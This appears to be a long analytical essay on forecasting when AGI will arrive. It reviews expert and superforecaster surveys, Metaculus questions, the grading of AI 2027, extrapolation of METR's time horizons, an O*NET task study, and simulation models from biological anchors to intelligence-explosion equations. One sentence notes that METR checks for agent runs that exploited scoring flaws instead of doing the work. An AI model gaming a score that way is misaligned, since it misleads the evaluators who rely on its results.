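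In spring 2026, LEAP participants forecast AI time horizons, the length of task (measured in skilled-human time) that an AI completes at a given success rate. The research organisation METR had put the best 80% horizon at 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was above the public's forecast and about 10% below the experts', with more than seven months of the year left.

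Cases like these somewhat overstate the bias. A record score can only rise, so a forecast for December that is too low can be proved wrong in May, while one that is too high can't be proved wrong until December. The first errors to show up will therefore tend to be underestimates, even if forecasters err equally in both directions. This doesn't explain the tournament's AI results, since the low probabilities participants gave those outcomes would have looked poor at any date.

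### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, made an unusual number of dated, numerical predictions. It describes a fictional company that automates coding and then builds superintelligence in 2027. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates how fast each predicted measure moved compared with the scenario. A pace of 100% matches the scenario, and 50% is half as fast.

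They estimated that overall progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. Progress on SWE-bench Verified was much slower. The scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%, a fifth of the predicted gain. They averaged over categories because seven of the 15 individual predictions concerned computing power, and they didn't want those to dominate. Averaging over the individual predictions would have given 75%.

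At 65% of the scenario's speed, the 21 months from publication to January 2027 become 32, so the scenario's final year would start at the end of 2027. The authors also expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow. With that adjustment, the progression from automated coding to superintelligence would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, with "about 75%" as the working figure, which would bring automated coding in mid-2027. Some of the rise may come from a change in what was graded, since the update dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, when SWE-bench had lagged, and the computing predictions for late 2025. The average may also be unfairly low because of one measure, how much AI speeds up research. The forecasters overestimated the existing speedup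 when they published the scenario, and the AI Futures Project says that correcting this starting point arguably makes the later grade too harsh.

The forecasters graded their own predictions, but they publish the individual grades, and a pace below 100% of the one they predicted hardly flatters them. Converting that pace into a date is the weaker step, because it assumes the scenario is correct apart from its speed, and the years graded so far include neither automated coding nor a takeoff to superintelligence.

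Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted AGI by 2027, a prediction that remains undecided. *Situational Awareness: a two year scorecard* (2026) grades three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade), two as open and two as too early to grade.

### Metaculus and the trouble with distant dates

Metaculus, a website where volunteers post forecasts and earn points for accuracy, runs two well-known questions about AGI. One, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), requires a single system to pass four tests: a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human in conversation; a set of language puzzles; the math section of the SAT, an American college-admissions test; and the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

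The companion question omits the word "weakly" and has stricter criteria. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, a play-money market, copies those criteria, which require the system to pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges who can send text, images and audio. The system must also answer expert questions across many fields, write code and assemble a model car. Neither question's criteria include doing people's jobs, so these dates aren't directly comparable with those for HLMI.

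Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts on questions like these went from about 50 years ahead to about five. Since 2025 the medians have stopped moving earlier:

| Date of reading | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | October 2027 | July 2032 |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | |
| March 2026 | | September 2032 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

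The February 2025 dates come from Metaculus, the October 2025 date from the question's page, and the March 2026 date from a copy kept by Longterm Wiki. The last row is from Metaculus's list of AGI questions on 26 July 2026.

The passage of time could account for the median's move from April 2027 to August 2028, which need not reflect a loss of confidence. In August 2025 the forecasters gave a 25% chance that weakly general AI would arrive by 9 January 2026. That date passed with the question still open. If they learned nothing else, their new median would be the date by which they had previously given a 62.5% chance of arrival (the 25% now ruled out plus half of the remaining 75%). Their earlier forecast reached 50% in April 2027 and 75% in June 2030. A straight line between those points puts 62.5% in November 2028, slightly later than the median that Metaculus showed in July.

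Metaculus analyzed its own AI forecasts on questions that had closed and found that they clearly beat naive baselines. It also disputed a claim that its yes-or-no forecasts were close to chance. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median forecast was much more accurate than a typical participant's, but it didn't beat a harder baseline, a rule that simply continued the current trend.

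In a betting market, anyone who spots a wrong price can profit from it, but this incentive to correct forecasts almost disappears when a bet takes decades to settle. Suppose a contract pays $1 in 2060 if AGI has arrived by then, and sells today for 40 cents. A trader who is sure that the probability is 50% expects to turn 40 cents into 50 over 34 years, a return of less than 0.7% a year. In a savings account at 4%, the same 40 cents would grow to about $1.50. She has no reason to buy, so the price can stay wrong. She may also doubt that the market will still exist in 2060, or that a dollar will be worth much in a world transformed by AGI.

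She could instead buy in the hope of selling at a higher price next year, but then she is betting on other traders' opinions. The tournament's organisers faced the same difficulty. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, and for some questions they also rewarded participants for predicting their peers' answers. Rewarding predictions about peers encourages effort on questions nobody can settle soon, but it favours participants who understand the other forecasters.

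### What accuracy on benchmarks can show

Consider two forecasters who both give a 90% chance that AI will master today's hardest benchmarks by 2030. One thinks that if this happens, AGI has a 70% chance of arriving by 2035. The other puts that chance at 10%. Leaving aside routes to AGI that bypass the benchmarks, their forecasts for 2035 are:

0.9 × 0.7 = 63% and 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%

If AI masters the benchmarks, both forecasters get the same excellent score, and their forecasts rise to 70% and 10%. They disagree only about the second factor, which the score doesn't measure.

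Real forecasters disagree in much this way. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. A crucial difference between them is how much they think benchmark scores reveal about progress towards AGI. Forecasters with short and long timelines don't agree completely about future benchmark scores. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores on FrontierMath, but the gap between the two groups' forecasts was too small for the results to clearly favour either one.

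AI can reach a milestone without settling anything, as happened with RE-Bench. In METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts and superforecasters agreed that they would learn little if AI beat humans on the benchmark's day-long tasks, because many already expected it by 2027. AI had done it by the end of 2025. Evidence that AI could outdo researchers on open-ended, month-long projects would have mattered more to them. When the two groups assumed such evidence, their median estimates of the chance of a threefold acceleration in AI development converged at about 20%.

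Such projects are hard to turn into a test. Benchmark tasks usually have clear instructions and quick feedback, but much paid work has neither. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*, Wiblin (2026) lists the gap between these clean tasks and messier work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting.

People who expect AGI soon can reasonably reply that a forecaster who keeps underestimating AI may be biased towards expecting slow progress in general, including on the remaining steps. Lifland reasoned this way in July 2022. After he and the forecasting crowd had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, he moved his median for AGI from about 2060 to about 2050, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The AI Digest forecasters' error on revenue strengthens this reply, because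 revenue depends on customers finding AI useful enough to pay for.

How much to correct a forecast for past errors depends on who made it. The tournament's superforecasters and LEAP's experts have mostly predicted slower progress than occurred, so their dates for AGI should probably be moved somewhat earlier. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress for 2025 than occurred, and the AI Digest's forecasters predicted too high a score on SWE-bench and too low a score on Cybench.

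If forecasts were unbiased, nobody could predict which way the next revision would go. The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in the AI Impacts surveys has moved earlier in every round, which suggests that respondents were slow to adjust. According to the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022. By January 2026 it had moved later, to December 2030. He may already have corrected for slow adjustment, and perhaps overcorrected.

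## Extrapolating from benchmarks

Instead of relying on her own or others' opinions, a forecaster can extend a measured trend. She needs a measure of AI ability that has risen steadily for years, and a level of it that would amount to AGI. Most benchmarks don't meet even the first requirement. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, models master a test too soon after its release for its scores to show a long trend, and nobody has yet written tests hard enough for the models of 2035. METR's time horizon avoids this problem by placing very easy and very hard tasks on a single scale, the time a skilled person takes to do them.

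### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures how long tasks take people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt self-contained tasks as fast as they can. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that the original tasks ranged from one second to 16 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person finishes in one hour and another in four, it counts as a two-hour task.

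An AI agent then makes six separate attempts at each task. METR scores the attempts automatically and checks for runs in which the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. It plots success against the logarithm of task length and fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (T / h)^b)

Here T is the length of the task, b sets how steeply success falls, and h is the 50% time horizon. When a task is as long as the horizon, T / h is 1 and the formula gives one half.

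On METR's first set of tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to figures collected on the forum LessWrong in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Those two points determine the curve, with b at about 0.8. On that curve, GPT-5 has a 20% chance of completing a task of about twelve and a half hours. The success rate therefore falls gradually as tasks get longer, and a model with a two-hour horizon still fails many half-hour tasks and completes some that take a person all day.

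METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts its results, explains that the horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent has a 50% chance on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

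### Rival doubling times

In January, METR (2026) re-estimated many of its horizons on a larger set of 228 tasks. The first five rows below come from that revision (METR corrected a further error in March). The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
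| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The January revision left that long-run figure at 196 days. But the doubling time is 131 days if the trend line starts in 2023 and 89 days if it starts in 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives about four months, which lies between those two figures.

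The choice of tasks also affects the growth rate. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old tasks and 131 on the new ones, although the two estimates used mostly the same models. In the revision, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% while those of the two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, which made the trend line steeper.

Equal steps on the scale may not be equally hard, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models crossed most of that range during 2024, from GPT-4o at about 6 minutes to o1 at about 40. This could explain part of the apparent acceleration since 2024, though not the later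 rise from one hour to twelve.

Errors in the human completion times affect the horizons much more than the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for failed human attempts and for tasks that few or no people completed. One plausible systematic error changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If every task is really half as long as METR thinks, the trend line shifts down and keeps its slope. The slope would change only if the error grew with task length, as it might if METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test that possibility.

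### From a doubling time to a date

Claude Opus 4.6 gives a starting point of about 12 hours in February 2026. A month of human work is about 167 hours and a year about 2,000. The number of doublings needed is the base-2 logarithm of the target divided by the starting point:

log₂(167 / 12) = 3.8 and log₂(2,000 / 12) = 7.4

Multiplying by each doubling time gives the dates:

| Doubling time | One-month horizon | One-year horizon |
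|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 0.9 years (January 2027) | 1.8 years (November 2027) |
| 4 months | 1.3 years (May 2027) | 2.5 years (July 2028) |
| 196 days | 2.0 years (February 2028) | 4.0 years (January 2030) |

Every date falls before or around 2030, and the uncertain starting point barely changes this. Even if the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was 5.3 hours, the bottom of its interval, the horizon would reach a work-year in September 2030 at the slowest rate. Requiring 80% success adds about a year. At the same slow rate, the horizon would grow from the Mythos preview's 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026 to a work-year in May 2031.

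A forecaster who accepts the slowest trend but expects AGI in January 2035 must think that AGI requires a horizon of about 600 years of human work. For January 2050, the horizon would be more than 100 billion years. Nobody has such a threshold in mind, so anyone who expects AGI in 2050 or never must think either that the trend will slow or that success on METR's tasks, however long, isn't the same as AGI. Someone who expects it in 2035 must hold a milder version of one of these beliefs.

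### Where the scale runs out

The starting point of 12 hours is already near the top of what METR could measure. Its January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them, and the other lengths are estimates. Measuring a model also requires tasks that it fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." When METR added the Mythos preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

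Other benchmarks reach their limit in the same way. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading tests often saturate within two years, and researchers have found test questions in the data that companies train on. A forecaster can conclude from a nearly perfect score that the test has become too easy, but she can't work out how far the model's ability extends beyond it.

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this ceiling by combining scores from many benchmarks, so new tests can extend the scale as old ones saturate. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166 points, Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. Astra also leads in mathematics, with 170, but trails Fable in software engineering, 164 to 167.

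Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and scores on OpenAI's internal version of the index have risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with about every five points. By that rule, the horizon doubles every 130 days at 14 points a year and every 111 days at 16.4, both close to four months.

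That agreement is encouraging, but it isn't independent evidence, because the rule comes from models that METR had already measured. The index also has no score that marks human-level work, so a forecaster who wants a date for AGI has to convert scores back into something like a time horizon or choose a threshold herself.

METR has since built harder tests. Its 20 November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, while models remain weaker at judgement than at coding.

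### Three curves through the same points

METR fits an exponential curve because that matched the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date. It rejects an S-curve because it has seen no slowing and because early data can't show where the curve would level off. But not knowing where a ceiling is doesn't rule one out.

The table below continues the series from 12 hours in three invented ways. In the middle column, the horizon doubles every four months. In the left column, it follows an S-curve that starts growing at nearly the same rate but levels off at 500 hours. In the right column, the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before.

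| Months from now | S-curve | Exponential | Faster than exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 33 hours | 34 hours | 35 hours |
| 12 | 82 hours | 96 hours | 125 hours |
| 24 | 306 hours | 768 hours | about 5,000 hours |
| 36 | 463 hours | 6,144 hours | about 45 million hours |

The right-hand curve reaches infinity after 40 months, because 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … months adds up to 40. The left-hand curve never reaches a work-year. After twelve months the highest value is about one and a half times the lowest, while the top of the interval for Opus 4.6 was more than twelve times the bottom. With measurements that noisy, a year of new data might not be enough to tell "AGI soon" from "never by this route".

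Early readings have already misled people. In August 2025, a commenter on tdo's post took GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes as strong evidence against the faster-than-exponential curve in *AI 2027*, which put it at four hours by the end of that year. The commenter was right that no model would reach four hours in 2025. But by May 2026 the Mythos preview had passed three hours, on a revised set of tasks, so progress was months behind the curve, not years.

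Anthropic's models now raise the same problem. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that METR, after an 11-week investigation at the company, estimated that the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that the public models alone are also consistent with a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change in the rate, but he thinks the scores of unreleased models rule this out.

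Outsiders can't easily check whether the rate really doubled. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Even if the rate did double, a single year of data can't easily distinguish a one-time change to a steeper exponential from the beginning of a curve that keeps steepening.

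### Clean tasks and real work

Even if the exponential holds, a work-year on METR's scale may not equal a year on the job. The people METR times are new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day. Someone who knows the project works much faster, up to ten times faster by one estimate Naam mentions. METR says an eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean AI can do eight hours of an experienced employee's work.

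The tasks are also tidier than most work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists differences that METR acknowledges. A program can score every task, no task involves other people or agents, and few penalise mistakes or require the agent to use a scarce resource sparingly. In METR's original study, no model of the time succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, which Witkin thinks should have been the headline result. METR later found that success dropped substantially when it judged an agent's whole output instead of running automatic tests.

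AI companies have begun to publish how often their agents succeed at the companies' own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Both rates are lower than the METR horizons would suggest, since Opus 4.6 had reached a 50% success rate on 12-hour tasks eight months earlier. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that serve OpenAI's models.

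Naam calculates that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, and Google's on tasks of about nine. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for vague requests and broken tools. Horizons extrapolated from the Epoch index are 33 and 41 times longer. Part of the gap probably arises because the two sides base task length on different people's time, and OpenAI's researchers already know their projects while METR's contractors don't. If this made a tenfold difference, the remaining gap would be three- to fourfold.

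Tests of judgement give similar results. In METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of its index.

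### Thousands of ordinary tasks

METR's tasks come mostly from software. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) takes its tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what each occupation does. The researchers used GPT-4 to keep the tasks where a language model might cut the time needed by at least 10%, and turned 6,648 of them into about 12,000 written assignments. Each assignment went to five of 41 models. Workers with experience of the job then rated the answers from 1 to 9. A 7 meant that the answer was just good enough for a manager to accept without edits, an 8 that it matched an average worker's, and a 9 that it was better than that.

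Across all the models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, about 50% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. On tasks of about an hour and a half, the best models' share of acceptable answers rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

Task length made little difference. When tasks were ten times as long, a 60% success rate fell by only 6.6 percentage points. On METR's original suite, GPT-5's success curve falls from 50% to about 13% over the same tenfold increase. Mertens and colleagues detected no effect of length in roughly half of the job families they examined.

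This makes the time horizon a poor measure of progress on such work, because where the curve is nearly flat, a modest gain in quality can produce a very large increase in task length. The study reports that the length of task that models can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, faster than any of METR's figures, but that success rises by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year. Both figures describe the same progress. If making a task ten times longer lowers success by 6.6 points, then a general improvement of 6.6 points lets models do tasks ten times as long at the old success rate.

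For this reason, their forecast for 2030 uses success rates. They estimate that the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. At that pace, a failure rate of 30% in late 2025 would halve twice, to 7.5%, by about 2030 or 2031. They project that in 2030 models will give an acceptable answer to 88–97% of these tasks, and an answer better than an average worker's to 78–91%. They call this an upper bound because it assumes that progress continues at its recent pace, while computing power and algorithms may both improve more slowly.

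Even the upper bound would not clearly be AGI. The study left out purely physical work and any task that GPT-4 rated as one a language model couldn't help with, and the LEAP panel's definition requires outperforming the 90th-percentile professional, not just the average worker. Jobs also involve tasks that depend on earlier ones. If a model does ten such tasks in a row and gets each right 92% of the time, it gets all ten right only 43% of the time, unless someone catches the errors along the way.

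### The case for the trend

Benchmarks have refuted the popular argument that long tasks will stay out of reach for language models because small errors compound, making success decay exponentially with the number of dependent steps. If GPT-5 made errors at a constant rate and couldn't recover from them, its 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes would imply a success rate of about 2% on tasks of 12.5 hours, but its fitted curve gives 20%. The horizon also grew from 3.5 minutes to about 12 hours in under three years, so the error rate did not stay fixed over that period.

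Cautious extrapolation has also produced forecasts that were too low. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of one hour in February 2025. If that had doubled every 196 days, it would have reached about three and a half hours when Opus 4.6 came out a year later, which is below the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6's horizon. In January 2026 Cotra, who studies such trends professionally, forecast a median horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and by March she thought her forecast was much too conservative.

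Progress has also been broad. METR looked at other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and found similar exponential trends at very different levels, though much of the data was weaker than for software. The O\*NET study found improvement across nearly the whole range of occupations that involve text. Gains on thousands of assignments that workers graded by hand would be hard to explain if companies were merely training models to pass a few famous tests.

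AI agents are also getting better at real research tasks. In March 2026 OpenAI's agents completed 23% of its two-to-four-hour tasks. By October they completed 35% of tasks twice that long. The length of task they could complete at the same success rate therefore more than doubled in about seven months, at least as fast as METR's long-run trend. OpenAI's staff may have changed which tasks they handed over as the agents got better, and the company warns of this, according to the Russian report. Naam finds that the 80% horizon grew much more slowly than either the METR trend or *AI 2027* implies, so the agents may be succeeding more often on long tasks without becoming reliable on short ones.

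The forecast date depends far more on the doubling rate than on the gap. A work-year is 12.9 doublings from Naam's 16 minutes at 80% success. Counting from October 2026, AI would reach a work-year in late 2029 with a doubling time of 89 days and in September 2033 with one of 196 days. If reliability on real work doubled only every two years, the date would be 2052. Forecasters can't yet know which of these rates will last, because OpenAI has published less than a year of such measurements, from a single company whose staff choose which tasks to hand over.

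## Simulation models of AI development

Extending a trend assumes that whatever has driven it so far will continue to drive it. A simulation model uses equations to describe the drivers: money, chips, researchers and, in newer models, the AI systems that help with the research. Some of the best-known AI forecasts are based on such models, including one for around 2050 and one for 2027.

### How a simulation produces a timeline

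The usual method is Monte Carlo simulation. The forecaster writes equations that turn a set of inputs, such as the growth of spending or the computing power that AGI needs, into an arrival year. She doesn't know the inputs exactly, so she gives each one a probability distribution. A computer draws one value for each input, runs the equations and records the year, then repeats this thousands of times. If 3,400 of 10,000 runs reach AGI by 2035, then F(2035) is 34%.

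Running the equations once, with every input at its median, is quicker than running them many times with different inputs, but it can give a very different date from the median of those runs. Suppose AGI requires two stages, each independently and equally likely to last one, two or nine years. The median lengths add up to four years, but only four of the nine possible combinations finish within four years, and the median total is ten years. AI Futures Project complains that several newspapers compared the most likely year in its old forecast with the result of a single run of its new model on median inputs, although the two figures aren't comparable.

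The spread of the runs reflects only uncertainty about the parameters, because every run uses the same equations. If those equations put no ceiling on progress, none of the runs will have one, even if there are ten million. A modeller can let some of the runs follow a different curve, but she has to choose the share herself.

### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report that became the standard reference for AI timelines. She asked when someone could afford to train a transformative AI, meaning one that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The calculation compares the computing power needed with the computing power available:

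effective computing power = dollars spent × computations per dollar × efficiency of algorithms

Nobody knew how much computation a transformative AI would need, so Cotra took estimates from biology. The lowest of her "anchors" was the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, roughly 10²⁴ operations. The highest was all the computation nervous systems performed over the course of evolution, roughly 10⁴¹. The other four were the computation needed to train a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and to train three versions of a brain-sized neural network that differed in how long the network must act before it learns whether it did well. She gave the three brain-sized networks a combined weight of 65%, the lifetime anchor 5%, and the genome and evolution anchors 10% each. The remaining 10% covered the possibility that none of the anchors was right.

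Cotra then projected how much computing power would be available. She assumed that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and double every two years until it hit 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Together these rates give about 1.3 doublings of effective computing power a year. The lowest and highest anchors are about 56 doublings apart, or 43 years at that pace, and longer once spending reaches its limit. The weights on the anchors therefore affect the date more than anything else in the model. With Cotra's weights, the median was around 2050.

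Two years later she moved her own median to about 2040, mostly because she had changed her mind about the model's structure. She now thought AI that could automate AI research would be enough, which is a lower bar. She also thought training on short tasks was more likely to work, and gave more weight to the chance that AI would speed up its own development.

Cotra's assumptions about growth in computation and algorithmic efficiency also look slow beside later data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that training computation has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010 and that algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year. Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 imply annual growth of about 1.9-fold and 1.3-fold, respectively. Combined, the later estimates imply nearly three times as many doublings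 a year. Spending can't grow at that rate for decades, but even a few such years would mean reaching every anchor sooner. Critics argued mostly about whether brains and evolution were sensible comparisons, but even if they were, the slow growth assumptions could have made the model's date too late.

### Letting AI speed up the research

Cotra's 2020 calculation took growth in computing power and progress in algorithms as given, so AI could not affect either. Tom Davidson's takeoff model, which Open Philanthropy published in 2023, includes AI's effect on both. Its main inputs are the training computation that AI would need to do all cognitive tasks, the smaller amount it would need to do 20% of them, and the returns to research on chips and software. As training runs grow, AI takes over more tasks, including research tasks, which makes the next chips and algorithms arrive sooner.

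The model's best-known output is the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. *The AI explosion might never happen* summarizes the result as a median of 2.9 years, with an 80% interval from 0.8 to 12.5 years. The estimate depends most on how much more training computation full automation is assumed to require than 20% automation. If it requires only ten times as much, companies get there quickly whether or not AI helps them, but if it requires a hundred thousand times as much, they need either many years or a great deal of help from AI.

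Epoch AI's GATE model, from 2025, adds the rest of the economy. As in Davidson's model, the share of work that AI can do rises with the size of the largest training run. Automation raises output, some of the extra output pays for more chips and research, and investors decide how much to spend based on the returns they expect. The model projects GDP, wages and investment as well as automation. Its dates, like Davidson's, depend heavily on how much computation full automation is assumed to require.

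GATE's default settings call for far more investment in AI than anyone was making. The model may leave out real obstacles, or investors may not believe its premise. Cunningham and colleagues describe a smaller version of the same loop inside a single company, where better models bring in revenue and revenue buys chips. They report that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but that outside investors still fund most of the companies' spending. The loop therefore depends largely on investors' expectations for now.

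### A small change in r

Once AI does the research, these models can either explode or slow down. The result depends largely on a single number, r. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, derive it from an equation that economists use for innovation:

dA/dt = c × E^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the quality of the software, for example how little computing power it needs to reach a given result, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. E is research effort, and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures the return to having more researchers working at the same time, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The ratio r = λ / β is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of research effort.

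Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. Putting this into the equation makes the growth rate of A proportional to A^(λ−β). Each doubling of A therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), and the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. If researchers working in parallel lose nothing to duplication, λ is 1, β is 1/r, and the factor becomes

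2^(1/r − 1)

This is 0.89 at r = 1.2, so the doublings get shorter, and 1.19 at r = 0.8, so they get longer. The first doubling in the table takes 4.5 months, the recent pace of software progress that Chan and colleagues use.

| Improvement in software | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousandfold (10 doublings) | 9.2 years | 3.8 years | 2.4 years |
| A millionfold (20 doublings) | 61 years | 7.5 years | 3.1 years |

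All of this begins after AI has automated AI research and assumes that nobody adds chips. If r is 0.8, people could still make progress by building more chips, at a pace that depends on how fast they can build them.

The best available estimates of r are too imprecise to choose a column. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose work Chan and colleagues rely on, estimated r from the history of three subfields of AI, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so the first two include values both above and below 1. They measured effort by counting the people who had published papers in each subfield, a crude measure of work that increasingly happens inside companies.

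Averaging the three central estimates gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, or r = 1.39. Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling would then take 76% as long as the one before. Progress would be ten times as fast as it is today within about 17 months.

A λ of 1.40 is odd, however, because it implies that twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as much progress. The original version of this model keeps λ at or below 1 because people duplicate each other's work, as Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). If λ is 1 and r stays at 1.39, each doubling takes 82% as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up takes about two years. If λ is 1 and β stays at 1.01, r falls to 0.99 and progress doesn't accelerate. The first case is probably closer to what the data support, because steady growth lets us estimate r, the ratio of λ to β, better than either exponent alone.

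The estimates of r may be too high. Companies were adding huge amounts of computing power while software improved, so some of the gains credited to researchers may have needed the extra chips. But most of the estimates also ignore improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make them too low. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, describe both problems and call the evidence preliminary.

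### The AI 2027 model and its critics

The timelines model that accompanied *AI 2027* in April 2025 forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do everything a leading AI company's best programmers do, but faster and more cheaply. One variant extrapolated METR's time horizon to a length the forecasters judged sufficient. The other estimated when AI would master the research benchmark RE-Bench, then added time for each gap between the benchmark and real work. Their median dates were 2027 and 2028, respectively.

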